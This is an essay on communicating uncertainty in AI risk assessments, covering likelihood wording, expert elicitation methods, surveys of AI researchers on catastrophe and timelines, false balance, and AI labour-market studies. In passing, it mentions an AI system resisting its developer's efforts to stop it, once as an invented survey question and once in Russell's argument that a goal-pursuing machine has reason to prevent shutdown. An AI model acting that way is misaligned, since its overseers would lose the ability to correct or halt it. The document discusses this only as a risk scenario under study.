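The general public isn't the only group that has this trouble. Verma, Howgego and Padma reported the reactions of two IPCC authors to the 2014 study. Shreekant Gupta thought that the IPCC should consider it carefully. N. H. Ravindranath saw no reason for change, since policymakers from 195 countries had been at the launch of a recent report and none had "raised any serious objection". But people who misread a word don't know that they have, so they don't object to it, just as nobody on Kent's board objected to "serious possibility".

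David Wark put a similar question to far more officials in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* (1964), which was published alongside Kent's article. In his survey, 240 American intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers gave a probability for each expression on a list. Wark counted a term as agreed if at least 70% of answers lay within 10 percentage points of the most common one. By that test, they agreed on "probably", "likely" and "almost certainly". More than a decade after the Yugoslav estimate, they still didn't agree on "serious possibility", for which the main range of answers was 25% to 95%.

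Wark also found that policy officers tended to assign lower probabilities to terms than analysts did. For "highly likely", the most common answer was 90% among analysts and 80% among policy officers. The difference was small and had exceptions, but the analysts write the documents that the policy officers read. A survey of IPCC authors by Kause and colleagues showed that climate scientists do no better with their own scale.

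### Negative words, severe outcomes and "could"

Some wording misleads even when writer and reader agree on the number. Kent worried about negative terms such as "improbable". If there is a 30% chance that a hostile country is building a weapon, the word is accurate, but it sounds like a reason to stop reading. "Unlikely" draws attention to why an event may not happen, while "a chance" draws attention to why it may. In Wark's survey, analysts most often put "some slight chance" at 10% and "unlikely" at 20%, yet many officials would prepare for an event described as having "some slight chance" and ignore one described as "unlikely".

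The British yardstick includes this kind of switch. When an estimate rises from 35% to 40%, the wording changes from "unlikely" to "a realistic possibility", so a small change in the evidence turns a reassuring sentence into an alarming one. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest stating the chances of both outcomes, such as dying and surviving. A panel could write "There is a 30% chance that the safeguard will fail within a year and a 70% chance that it will hold". This is slightly longer, but it lets readers decide which outcome to focus on.

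Budescu and colleagues cite research by Anthony Patt and Daniel Schrag, who found that writers and readers interpret likelihood words differently and that the severity of the event affects the interpretation. Patt and Schrag suspected that this leads the public to underestimate the probabilities in climate reports. It's hard to say which way the effect would go for AI, where some readers expect scientists to exaggerate risks and others expect them to play risks down. Either way, "unlikely" may mean something different in a chapter on loss of control than in a chapter on energy use.

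A vaguely described event makes likelihood words even harder to interpret. In the 2009 experiment, readers gave "likely" a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights, cold nights and cold days" than in one about a 4-metre rise in sea level. The two sentences differed in other ways too, but readers who aren't sure what counts as the event will struggle to judge how probable it is. "An AI-assisted attack that cuts power to a million people" is therefore a better description than "a major AI incident".

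The most common vague likelihood words in AI reports are "could", "may" and "might", which don't specify a probability. People still give them one when asked, and in Wark's survey the most common answer for all three was 50%. Part of that may be an artefact, because Wark recorded a range of answers as its midpoint, so anyone who ticked everything from 10% to 90% also counted as 50%. But a reader who does take "could" to mean an even chance will be far off about most of the risks in an AI report. Readers also disagree about how to rank these words. In an online quiz that Kucharski describes in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, people split almost evenly on whether "could happen" or "might happen" is more likely.

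Kent allowed "possible" only for something important whose likelihood nobody could estimate, and he banned modifiers, as in "serious possibility" and "distinct possibility". His rule is better than none, but it relies on readers knowing it. Intelligence officers needed it partly because their superiors would not accept "It is impossible to estimate". A scientific panel can write "We cannot estimate how likely this is", and should write that instead of "could" whenever it is true. If the panel does have an estimate, "could" leaves readers without it. The UK government gives "if X were to occur then Y might happen" as an example of wording that implies a judgement without stating it clearly.

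### What numbers do to trust

The usual objection to numbers is that they look more precise than the evidence behind them. British intelligence uses words for this reason, since few of its judgements rest on quantitative data. A range mostly answers the objection, because "likely (60–75%)" implies less precision than "67%" and shows the spread that "likely" alone leaves out.

Panels may also fear that admitting uncertainty about their figures will make readers trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, using five experiments with a total of 5,780 participants, including a field experiment on the BBC News website. People who read about the uncertainty around a figure did see it as less certain, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when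 the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range. The figures were current statistics on topics such as immigration, not forecasts of unprecedented events, so the result may not fully apply to AI. It is still evidence against treating vague phrases as the safe choice.

Writers also have a less respectable reason for preferring words to numbers. Kent thought that people faced with a difficult estimate look for an expression that seems definite but absolves them of responsibility. If a panel writes "a real risk" and nothing happens, nobody can show that it was wrong. If it writes "70%", others can check its accuracy, but only over many such forecasts. To be accountable in this way, panel members would have to accept that some newspapers will unfairly criticize them after a single miss.

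### Language models as readers and drafters

Many officials will now first encounter an assessment through a chatbot's summary, and some of the people drafting it will use a language model to polish the text. Either use may change "unlikely" to "possible".

Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested whether models can choose the right words for a given probability. They simulated predictions with known probabilities and gave nine models 100 values sampled from each. The models picked one of the IPCC's seven likelihood terms and one of seven terms for how certain the prediction was, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain". The researchers varied the subject, from floods and cancer to restaurant tips, and repeated each test ten times. They use "calibration" to mean whether a model uses stronger words for higher numbers, which is narrower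 than its meaning for forecasters.

Most models gave fairly stable answers when asked the same question again, but generally scored poorly on this measure. The study's title fits the small models that made up most of the sample, but not GPT-5.4, the most capable of the nine. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for likelihood, never changed its answer on a repeat, and was on average within 8 percentage points of the reference values for each term. The smaller models were off by 24 to 41 points and tended to overstate how likely things were. The likelihood result is reassuring for officials who use a leading model.

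Even GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37 on certainty, and every model kept to a few moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain". Giving the models the summary statistics directly did not help. It was arguably reasonable for a model never to call a prediction "highly uncertain", because even the least certain predictions in the test had a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points at most. GPT-5.4's score also rose to 0.57 when the researchers used a different measure of spread. Still, the models were bad at distinguishing firmer estimates from weaker ones, a distinction a minister needs when deciding whether to wait for more evidence.

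Confidence labels raise a similar problem. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, removed the labels from 300 IPCC statements and had language models predict them. The best model without web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 48.7% of the time, hardly better than GPT-4's 47% in the Lacombe group's 2023 tests. The models' labels were mostly too confident, especially for statements that the IPCC had graded low or medium, and longer reasoning made this overconfidence worse. With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 89.3% of the time.

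Much of the jump probably came from looking up the answer, since the IPCC's reports are online with the labels printed after the sentences. Looking it up is the right method for someone who wants a faithful summary. A model can pass on a label that is in the text but can't reliably reconstruct a missing one. A panel's probability is therefore more likely to reach the official if it is printed in the sentence than if it depends on a table 80 pages earlier.

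Neither study tested summaries of whole reports, so a panel should run its own check. It can ask several widely used chatbots to summarise the draft in a page, then compare each likelihood in the summaries with the draft. The panel can use a lookup table instead of a language model to turn numbers into words, since the table will always convert 72% to "likely".

### A drafting procedure

A writing team could put all this into practice in the following order.

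1. Describe the event and the date so precisely that a stranger could later decide whether it happened.
2. Have each member write down a probability before anyone proposes a word.
3. Agree on a range, then take the term from one published scale, with no synonyms.
4. Print the range beside the term every time, and make it narrower than the scale's own range if the evidence allows.
5. If the term is negative or the outcome severe, give the probability of the opposite outcome as well.
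6. Search the draft for "could", "may", "might", "possible" and "cannot rule out". Replace each one that stands for a judgement with an estimate, or with a statement that the panel cannot make one.
7. Put the confidence level and its reason in a separate sentence.
8. Show the key sentences to a dozen officials who did not work on the report, in each language, and ask what probability they took from them. Rewrite any sentence whose readings fall outside the printed range.

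Bengio and colleagues found that it "remains uncertain" whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI in cybersecurity. The passage below is an example of how that finding might be written using the American scale, with invented figures.

> In 2028, attackers will likely (60–75%) exploit a larger share of newly discovered software flaws before a fix is available than they did in 2025. There is a 25–40% chance that the share will stay the same or fall. We have low confidence in these estimates because most of the data come from companies that sell security products.

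The new version is narrower than the old one, since attackers also steal passwords and deceive employees, and the panel would need more sentences to cover those methods. But an official can use it to decide how much to spend on faster repairs, and anyone with the data can check it in 2029. If the members' estimates had ranged from 20% to 80%, as they did on Kent's board, the panel would have to report that range instead, because no word on any scale covers it.

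## Collecting expert judgements and reporting their range

When no study provides a probability, a panel has to ask experts to estimate one. Doing this through a structured procedure is called expert elicitation. The procedure matters as much as the choice of experts, because the same people can give very different numbers if the wording of the question changes or if they hear each other's reasons first.

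### Four ways to ask

In an open survey, the organisers write to everyone in a defined group, such as all recent authors at certain conferences. Each person answers once, alone, and the organisers publish the distribution of answers. Surveys can reach thousands of people and are the best way to see how opinion varies across a field. However, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that they may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field. Averaging many answers removes the errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that everybody shares.

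The RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to let experts learn from each other without meeting. Experts answer anonymously and give reasons, read a coordinator's summary of the replies, and answer again, usually for two to four rounds. The median of the last round is the group's answer. Because nobody knows who wrote what, a junior researcher can contradict a famous one. In a 1999 review of experiments by Gene Rowe and George Wright, Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate judgements in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. Many of those experiments used students and general-knowledge questions, so they are weak evidence about experts forecasting new technology. Answers also tend to converge from round to round, and some of that may be conformity. A Delphi panel should therefore publish the first round as well as the last.

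The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which researchers at the University of Melbourne developed, adds a discussion among the experts. Each expert first writes down a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate, in that order, to discourage overconfidence. A facilitator then shows the group all the answers without names, and the experts discuss what the question means and what evidence bears on it, without having to agree. Each expert revises their estimates in private, and the facilitator averages the results. Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol with 76 people in eight groups, who forecast 14 measurable events on the Great Barrier Reef. The pooled estimates almost always beat those of individuals, and the discussion improved them further, partly by clearing up ambiguous wording.

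Roger Cooke's method, which nuclear safety and volcano specialists have used, gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. The experts answer questions whose true values the organisers know or soon will, and give a range for each that they are 90% sure contains the true value. With 20 questions, about 18 of the true values should fall inside an expert's ranges. An expert who captures only ten gets little or no weight, and among the well-calibrated experts, those with narrower ranges get more. Abigail Colson and Cooke compared this method with equal weighting in 33 studies, using test questions they had held back, and the weighted answers scored better in 26. The gain came from narrower ranges, since equal weighting was slightly better calibrated.

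Cooke's method is hard to use for the largest AI risks, because its test questions have to resemble the real question and there are no past AI catastrophes to ask about. When Epoch AI, a research organisation, checked forecasts of AI progress in 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. Weights based on those forecasts would have left the disagreement about timing almost unchanged.

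For a panel of AI experts considering a dozen key questions, a protocol like IDEA is probably the best choice, because many disagreements about AI turn out to be about definitions. A survey of the wider field can then show whether the panel's members hold unusual views.

### Combining five answers

Suppose five experts, after two rounds, put the chance of the 200 million loss at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. The minister wants one number, but three common formulas for combining these estimates give different results.

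| Formula | Result | Should the minister pay for the safeguard (threshold 5%)? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 15.2% | Yes |
| Median | 5% | Exactly on the line |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.0% | No |

The mean is the sum, 76.1%, divided by five. The median is the middle answer. For the third formula, the panel converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), which gives about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.25 and 1. Their product is 1.33 × 10⁻⁷, and its fifth root is 0.0421. Converting these odds back to a probability gives 0.0421/1.0421, or 4.0%.

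The mean is the right summary for a minister who thinks the five experts are equally likely to have the correct figure. But the 50% answer accounts for 10 of the mean's 15.2 percentage points, and lowering the smallest answer from one in a thousand to one in a million would hardly change the mean.

No single expert can move the median far, which is useful if somebody may have misread the question or exaggerated to get attention. But the median doesn't show how far away the other answers are. If the median is 5%, the two highest answers could be 6% and 7%, or 90% and 95%.

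The geometric mean of odds gives a disagreement between 0.1% and 1% the same weight as one between 5% and about 34%, since both are roughly tenfold differences in odds. This suits answers that differ by orders of magnitude. It also handles new evidence consistently. If a laboratory result triples every expert's odds, the pooled odds triple too, which isn't true of the mean. However, it is very sensitive to very low answers. If the first expert said one in a million, the result would drop from 4.0% to 1.0%, and a single answer of zero would make the result zero.

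Performance weights would give yet another figure. If only the experts who said 1% and 20% passed the test, and their weights were three quarters and one quarter, the weighted average would be 5.75%.

There is no mathematical way to decide which formula to use for combining the answers, so a panel should choose one before it sees them, then report the formula and the spread. If five experts all say 5%, every formula gives 5%. But if their answers differ by a factor of 500, it may be worth the minister finding out why before spending 10 million. A panel with only five answers can print them all, while one with hundreds can print the median, the range of the middle half and a chart of the rest.

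### The 2023 survey of AI authors

The most quoted figures on AI and extinction come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, an open survey that Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) ran in autumn 2023. They wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in at least one of six leading venues the year before, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%. Each respondent saw one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random.

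| Outcome in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or such disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The third outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more probable, yet the experts' median estimate for it was twice as high. Mentioning a cause apparently made the outcome easier to imagine. The medians and means also differ, as in the five-expert example, so a newspaper could accurately report either 5% (the median) or 16% (the mean) for the first question.

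Wording affected the answers about timing far more. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but for every *occupation* the date was 2116. The format of the question also mattered. On the task question, respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years implied a 50% chance after 34 years, compared with 17 years for those who gave years for fixed probabilities. The dates also depend on how the analysts fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement.

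Critics have objected to the survey's questions and to who answered them. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If many researchers had declined for that reason, those who did respond would be more worried about AI than researchers in general.

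Katja Grace's *FAQ* on the survey's methodology gives good reasons to doubt that this had much effect. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", the organisers paid respondents, and about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so people already worried about AI didn't produce the result. In the journal version, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues add that most groups responded at similar rates.

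That defence also gives a reason to doubt the 5% figure. If people who can hardly remember thinking about the subject give the same answer as everyone else, 5% may be what people write when they mean "small, but not zero". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, have had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. The survey is strong evidence that concern about extinction isn't confined to a fringe, but it gives little reason to put the probability at 5% rather than 0.5%.

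Researchers' estimates of the probability of extinction don't show whether it worries them more than other risks. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which researchers wrote down their concerns in their own words. Existential risk didn't reach the top ten, and only 3% named it as their greatest worry. Someone can put the probability of extinction at 5% and still worry more about disinformation, so this result doesn't conflict with surveys that ask for probabilities.

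### Newer results

Grace ran another round in 2024, but its results were still to come when the FAQ appeared. The most recent detailed figures on catastrophe come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, a regular survey of computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, superforecasters and the public. In its ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, participants estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians for experts:

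| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Comparing these with the 5% from 2023 doesn't show whether researchers have become more or less worried, because the outcome, the sample and the assumptions about progress are all different. A better way to measure changing opinion is to ask the same people the same question twice. In the spring of 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters repeated a forecast they had made nine months earlier, rating on a ten-point scale how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Their views changed slightly. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

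A Delphi study produced more alarming estimates. Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 international experts over three rounds in late 2025. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each have at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if current trends continue. With pragmatic safeguards, the number fell to five. But the study defined "catastrophic" much more broadly than LEAP did. The University of Queensland (2026) gives the thresholds as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights.

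Even allowing for this, the two sets of answers are hard to reconcile. If each of 18 independent risks had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2031. Together, these imply about a 16% chance by 2031, even though LEAP's threshold is mostly lower. The 18 risks surely overlap, and the Delphi experts may have counted losses that build up slowly, while LEAP asked about a single event. Still, people who rate risks one at a time often give figures that add up to more than they would accept for the total, so a panel should ask for the total as well.

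Researchers' views on policy may have changed too. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In Grace's 2023 survey, only 34.7% of respondents thought slower progress would be better for humanity, and 38.4% preferred faster progress. But the new survey asked about slowing or stopping frontier AI, while Grace's asked which global pace of progress would make respondents most optimistic, so the difference between the figures doesn't measure how far opinion has shifted.

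### A pilot study on faster AI research

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* cites a pilot study on whether AI could speed up its own development. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting, and ten superforecasters, to estimate the chance that some two-year period before 2029 will bring as much AI progress as the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

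They measured progress in "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power, and its algorithms need half as much computing power for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold.

The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Participants then answered again, assuming that AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The experts' median rose only to 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%. The gap shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5, far more than any question had narrowed the gap on catastrophe in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues. Participants would have learned little from good results on day-long research tasks, since many already expected AI to achieve them by 2027. An official who wants early warning should therefore ask for tests on month-long projects.

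The groups remained far apart on what would follow. For each of four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID and a doubling or halving of world energy use within a year, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold acceleration of AI progress didn't close this gap, perhaps partly because the groups pictured different things. The experts generally took such an acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence, while the superforecasters were split on that. A discussion before the final answers, as in IDEA, might have exposed this difference.

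With eight people, the median is the midpoint between the fourth- and fifth-highest answers, so one person changing their answer can move it by several percentage points. METR calls the results only suggestive, and notes that the experts don't represent the field and that participants differed by several orders of magnitude on some questions. It is fair to summarize this study as "the median of eight forecasters was 20%", but misleading to write "experts put the chance at 20%".

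### What to print beside a range

A panel can report an elicitation properly in a few lines. The figures in this example are invented.

> In October 2026 we asked all 32 writers, "What is the probability that, before 1 January 2031, an AI system will keep operating for 30 days against its developer's efforts to stop it?" After one discussion, 24 answered. Their answers ranged from 0.1% to 50%, with a median of 4%. Eleven answers were 1% or lower, nine were 20% or higher, and four were in between.

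Readers need to know who was asked because the choice of group can affect the result more than anything else. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an event at Harvard where organisers asked the audience a question adapted from the first one in Grace's survey. The median answer was around 50%, ten times the researchers' 5%. The audience had chosen to attend, the wording had changed slightly and two years had passed, so the comparison is weak evidence of what students or the public think. A headline that mentioned only "a survey" would leave all of this out. Readers also need to know how many people answered. The eight writers missing from the example may have stayed silent because they think nobody can estimate such a thing, and the panel should report that view too.

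The exact question can change what a number means. LEAP asked its experts when most of its panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists, assuming they do so before 2100. The median answer was 2050, and the median chance of their agreeing before 2100 was 80%. Combining the two medians gives about a 40% chance of agreement by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), while a reader who overlooked the condition would assume 50%.

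In another case, experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This was not the event the experts had forecast, because the models had already been released, but an official could easily mistake it for that event.

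The date of a forecast matters most when the forecast concerns capabilities close to current ones. In spring 2026, LEAP's median expert expected the best AI model to manage 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a model that had reached 3.1 hours.

Finally, the panel should state whether a wide range comes from two camps or a continuum of views. In a Council on Foreign Relations survey of 350 experts, 46% expected the ability to build frontier AI to remain with a few actors in 2035 and 54% expected it to spread to dozens, with few in between. The first group probably expects progress to keep requiring enormous computing power, and the second expects breakthroughs that make frontier AI cheap to build. An average would describe a moderately concentrated industry that hardly anyone expects. Governments would do better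 to prepare for both outcomes and track the cost of training a leading model.

Grace's respondents look more like a continuum. Of those who judged the long-run effects of human-level AI, 64% gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, so dividing them into optimists and pessimists would misrepresent most of them. Some of the range's width may also come from each expert's own uncertainty, as in the economists' growth forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in its forecasts to this uncertainty and the other half to differences between experts. A panel can separate the two by asking each member for a range as well as a best estimate. If the ranges largely overlap, the members share the same uncertainty and more research may help all of them, but if the ranges don't overlap, the members disagree and the panel needs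 to explain why.

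## Avoiding false balance between expert views

Once a panel knows what its experts think, it has to decide how much space to give each view. Giving every view equal space misleads readers when one view has much better evidence or many more experts behind it, even though it looks fair. Media critics call this mistake false balance.

In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) documented false balance in American coverage of climate change. They sampled 636 articles from four leading newspapers between 1988 and 2002. Of the 340 on the causes of warming, 53% gave roughly equal attention to human causes and to purely natural ones. Another 35% presented both but stressed the human contribution, the approach closest to what climate scientists thought.

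At first, in 1988 and 1989, most articles stressed human causes. This changed around 1990, as a small group of sceptics became prominent and government officials overtook scientists as the most cited sources. In a draft plan leaked in 1998, industry groups proposed to measure success partly by the share of articles that raised questions about climate science. A rule that gives each side equal space benefits anyone who can organise an opposing side.

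Boykoff and Boykoff also found that 78% of articles on what to do about warming gave balanced coverage to urgent, mandatory action and cautious, voluntary action, and they counted this as bias. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) rightly objects that this confuses scientific findings with judgments about what ought to be done. How much to spend on a risk depends partly on values, and on questions of value a panel has no reason to favour the majority of scientists. It should weigh views by their evidence only when those views are about facts.

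### Why readers can't simply correct for it

The usual advice to journalists is to quote both sides and say how many experts support each. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) tested whether this works when readers have exact numbers.

In three similar experiments, nearly 800 Americans estimated the overall critics' scores of ten unnamed films. Everyone saw how many reviews were positive, mixed and negative. Some also read a line from the most positive review and one from the most negative, labelled as such. These readers were worse at distinguishing films that critics agreed were good from films that divided critics. The effect was modest, and largest when participants had to rate each excerpt first, which forced them to read it.

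A fourth experiment used a real panel of economists. Each of 393 participants saw one statement and the percentages of economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. For example, 93% agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules, and 2% disagreed. Participants who also read one comment from each side perceived less agreement among the economists on the two high-consensus statements, and were less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. The comments made little difference on the two statements that divided the economists.

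Koehler suggests several explanations but did not test them against each other. People may fail to discount a comment even when they know somebody chose it because it was unusual. Two opposing quotes may make them think of two camps, and so judge expert opinion to be closer to evenly split. Alternatively, the conflict may make the whole subject feel uncertain. Participants were also more willing to base policy on the economists' opinion when the comment from the economist who agreed came first.

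The participants had no strong views on these subjects and spent only a few minutes on the task, so officials reading about AI may react differently. Still, the result suggests that when 95% of a panel accept a finding, quoting someone from each side will make the agreement seem weaker to readers, even if the report gives the percentage. Stating the consensus plainly does help, though. Northwestern University's *The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting* describes an experiment in which such a statement reduced the weight readers gave to people who deny climate change.

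### Why counting experts works less well for AI

Koehler could cite agreement of about 97% on human-caused warming because climate scientists are a recognisable group. But people dispute who counts as an expert on the future risks of AI.

Machine learning researchers know how the systems work, but many have never studied how one might escape control. Safety researchers have studied this, but some chose the field because they were already worried, so a count of their views partly reflects who entered the field. Superforecasters have a record of accuracy, mostly on questions that resolve within two years. Economists know how labour markets adjusted to earlier machines but may misjudge the effects of future ones.

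The choice of who counts as an expert can decide the result. Suppose 10% of 1,000 machine learning researchers think a danger is serious, and so do 90% of 100 safety researchers. A panel that counts everyone will report that 17% of experts are worried (190 out of 1,100), while one that counts only the safety researchers will report 90%. Neither figure is false, and no neutral definition of "expert" will settle which one to use, so the panel should report the two groups' results separately and give the reason for trusting each group.

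Counts of expert opinion also go out of date. A ten-year-old poll of climate scientists is still a fair guide to what they think causes warming. But Katja Grace's survey of AI researchers dates from autumn 2023, almost three years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and some respondents will have changed their minds in one direction or the other.

Finally, experts who read the same papers and work in the same few laboratories tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of *r*, the average of *n* equally good experts is as accurate as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With 100 experts and a correlation of 0.2, that is 100/20.8, or about five. Adding another 900 experts would hardly help, since the formula never rises above 1/*r*, which is five in this case. A majority of 80 to 20 may therefore reflect only a few independent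 lines of reasoning, and a panel learns more by identifying those than by counting the experts on each side.

### Two opposite complaints

People on both sides of the argument about catastrophic risk can accuse an assessment of false balance.

Some think that dismissive views get more room than the evidence allows. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set out the argument behind this complaint in *Human Compatible* (2019), before either international assessment existed. He went through the common reasons for dismissing the danger and found that they did not hold up. One is that people could switch a dangerous machine off, but a machine pursuing a goal has a reason to prevent this. If someone calls loss of control "implausible" without having considered such a point, their opinion carries little information, and printing it beside a worked-out argument makes it look like a competing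 finding. The complaint is reasonable, because many AI experts have had little exposure to AI safety.

Some sceptics know the case for AI risk very well. Those in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues could summarise it accurately and remained unconvinced. Also, refuting a bad argument that AI is safe does not provide evidence that it is dangerous.

Others think that extinction gets too much space. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) that the published probabilities are guesses, because there are no comparable past events to count and no tested theory to calculate from. Thomas Dietterich has similarly complained about the "AI-doomer" perspective of Grace's survey questions. On this view, papers that build on one another's guesses are still guesswork, however many there are, and they take space away from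 harms that people are suffering now.

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* offers some support for this. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the 2025 edition had covered. Going by the table of contents, loss of control received about eight pages, the most of any of the eight risks. But that is only a page more than cyberattacks, and the UN panel covers most of the omitted subjects. The argument about guesses also applies to low estimates, because if nobody can justify a probability of 10%, nobody can justify 0.1% either.

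Both complaints come partly from people who worked on the 2026 edition. Russell, Narayanan and Dietterich were senior advisers to it, and Kapoor was one of its writers.

Both complaints assume that the more space a view gets, the more weight the panel gives it. A theoretical argument with several steps takes longer to explain than a measured result, and a panel can give it an extra paragraph while stating that there is little evidence for it. The panel should also give a reason whenever it writes "some experts find this implausible" or "some experts find this likely".

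### Economists who disagree about jobs

In the executive summary of the 2026 edition, some economists expect new jobs to offset the losses, while others argue that automation "could significantly reduce employment and wages". Only the first view is a forecast, although the two sound opposed. According to the chapter on labour markets, the large losses follow if AI surpasses human performance "across nearly all tasks", a condition the summary leaves out. An economist who thinks AI is unlikely to do so in the next 20 years can agree with both groups.

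Experts do disagree about whether AI will reach full automation and whether people will find new kinds of work if it does. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. This supports the view that new work will appear, but it is good evidence only about earlier machines and weaker evidence about a machine that could do the new jobs too. The case for large losses rests mainly on economic models, which show what follows from full automation but not how likely it is.

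The evidence on what has happened so far needs the same care. The UN panel says institutions explain why one study found a 15% decline for young Americans while another found near-zero results in Denmark, but the two studies differ in almost every respect.

The American figure comes from payroll records. The latest revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) puts the gap at 19%. The first version, a year earlier, put it at 13%, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. The Danish study, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), links surveys of chatbot use to official employment records.

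| | American study | Danish study |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Aged 22 to 25, in occupations exposed to AI | In 11 exposed occupations, not only the young |
| Compared with | Peers in less exposed occupations | Workers who did not use chatbots or whose employers did not encourage them |
| Outcome | Number employed | Earnings and recorded hours |
| Period | Up to June 2026 | Surveys in 2023 and 2024 |
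| Result | 19% gap | No effect larger than 1% |

"Exposed" means that AI could do or assist with many of the tasks in a job, whether or not anyone in that job uses it. A "relative" decline can also be larger than the actual fall in employment. If employment of young people falls by 5% in exposed occupations and grows by 12% in the others, the relative decline is 15% (0.95/1.12 = 0.85).

A gap of this size can also disappear in a wider average. Suppose workers aged 22 to 25 make up 8% of an exposed occupation. If their number falls by 15% and the number of older workers stays the same, employment in the occupation falls by 1.2%. If exposed occupations provide a quarter of all jobs, total employment falls by 0.3%, which few studies could detect.

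The results therefore do not contradict each other, and they are not good evidence that AI has affected the two countries differently. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no economy-wide job losses in the United States and no comparable gap among experienced workers. Bengio and colleagues cite another American study that found no link between AI and overall employment, and a British one in which firms with high exposure slowed their hiring, especially of junior staff. Studies have thus found no overall effect in the United States and signs of trouble for young workers outside it. Danish institutions may still protect young workers, but showing this would require repeating the American comparison with Danish data for the same years.

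Economists disagree about the cause of the American gap, and one rival explanation is the sharp change in interest rates. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reply that rates affect employment in general but poorly explain the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring. They are defending their own paper, so a panel should look for an outside analysis before treating the question as settled.

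A panel could rewrite the passage like this, filling in the letters from a short survey:

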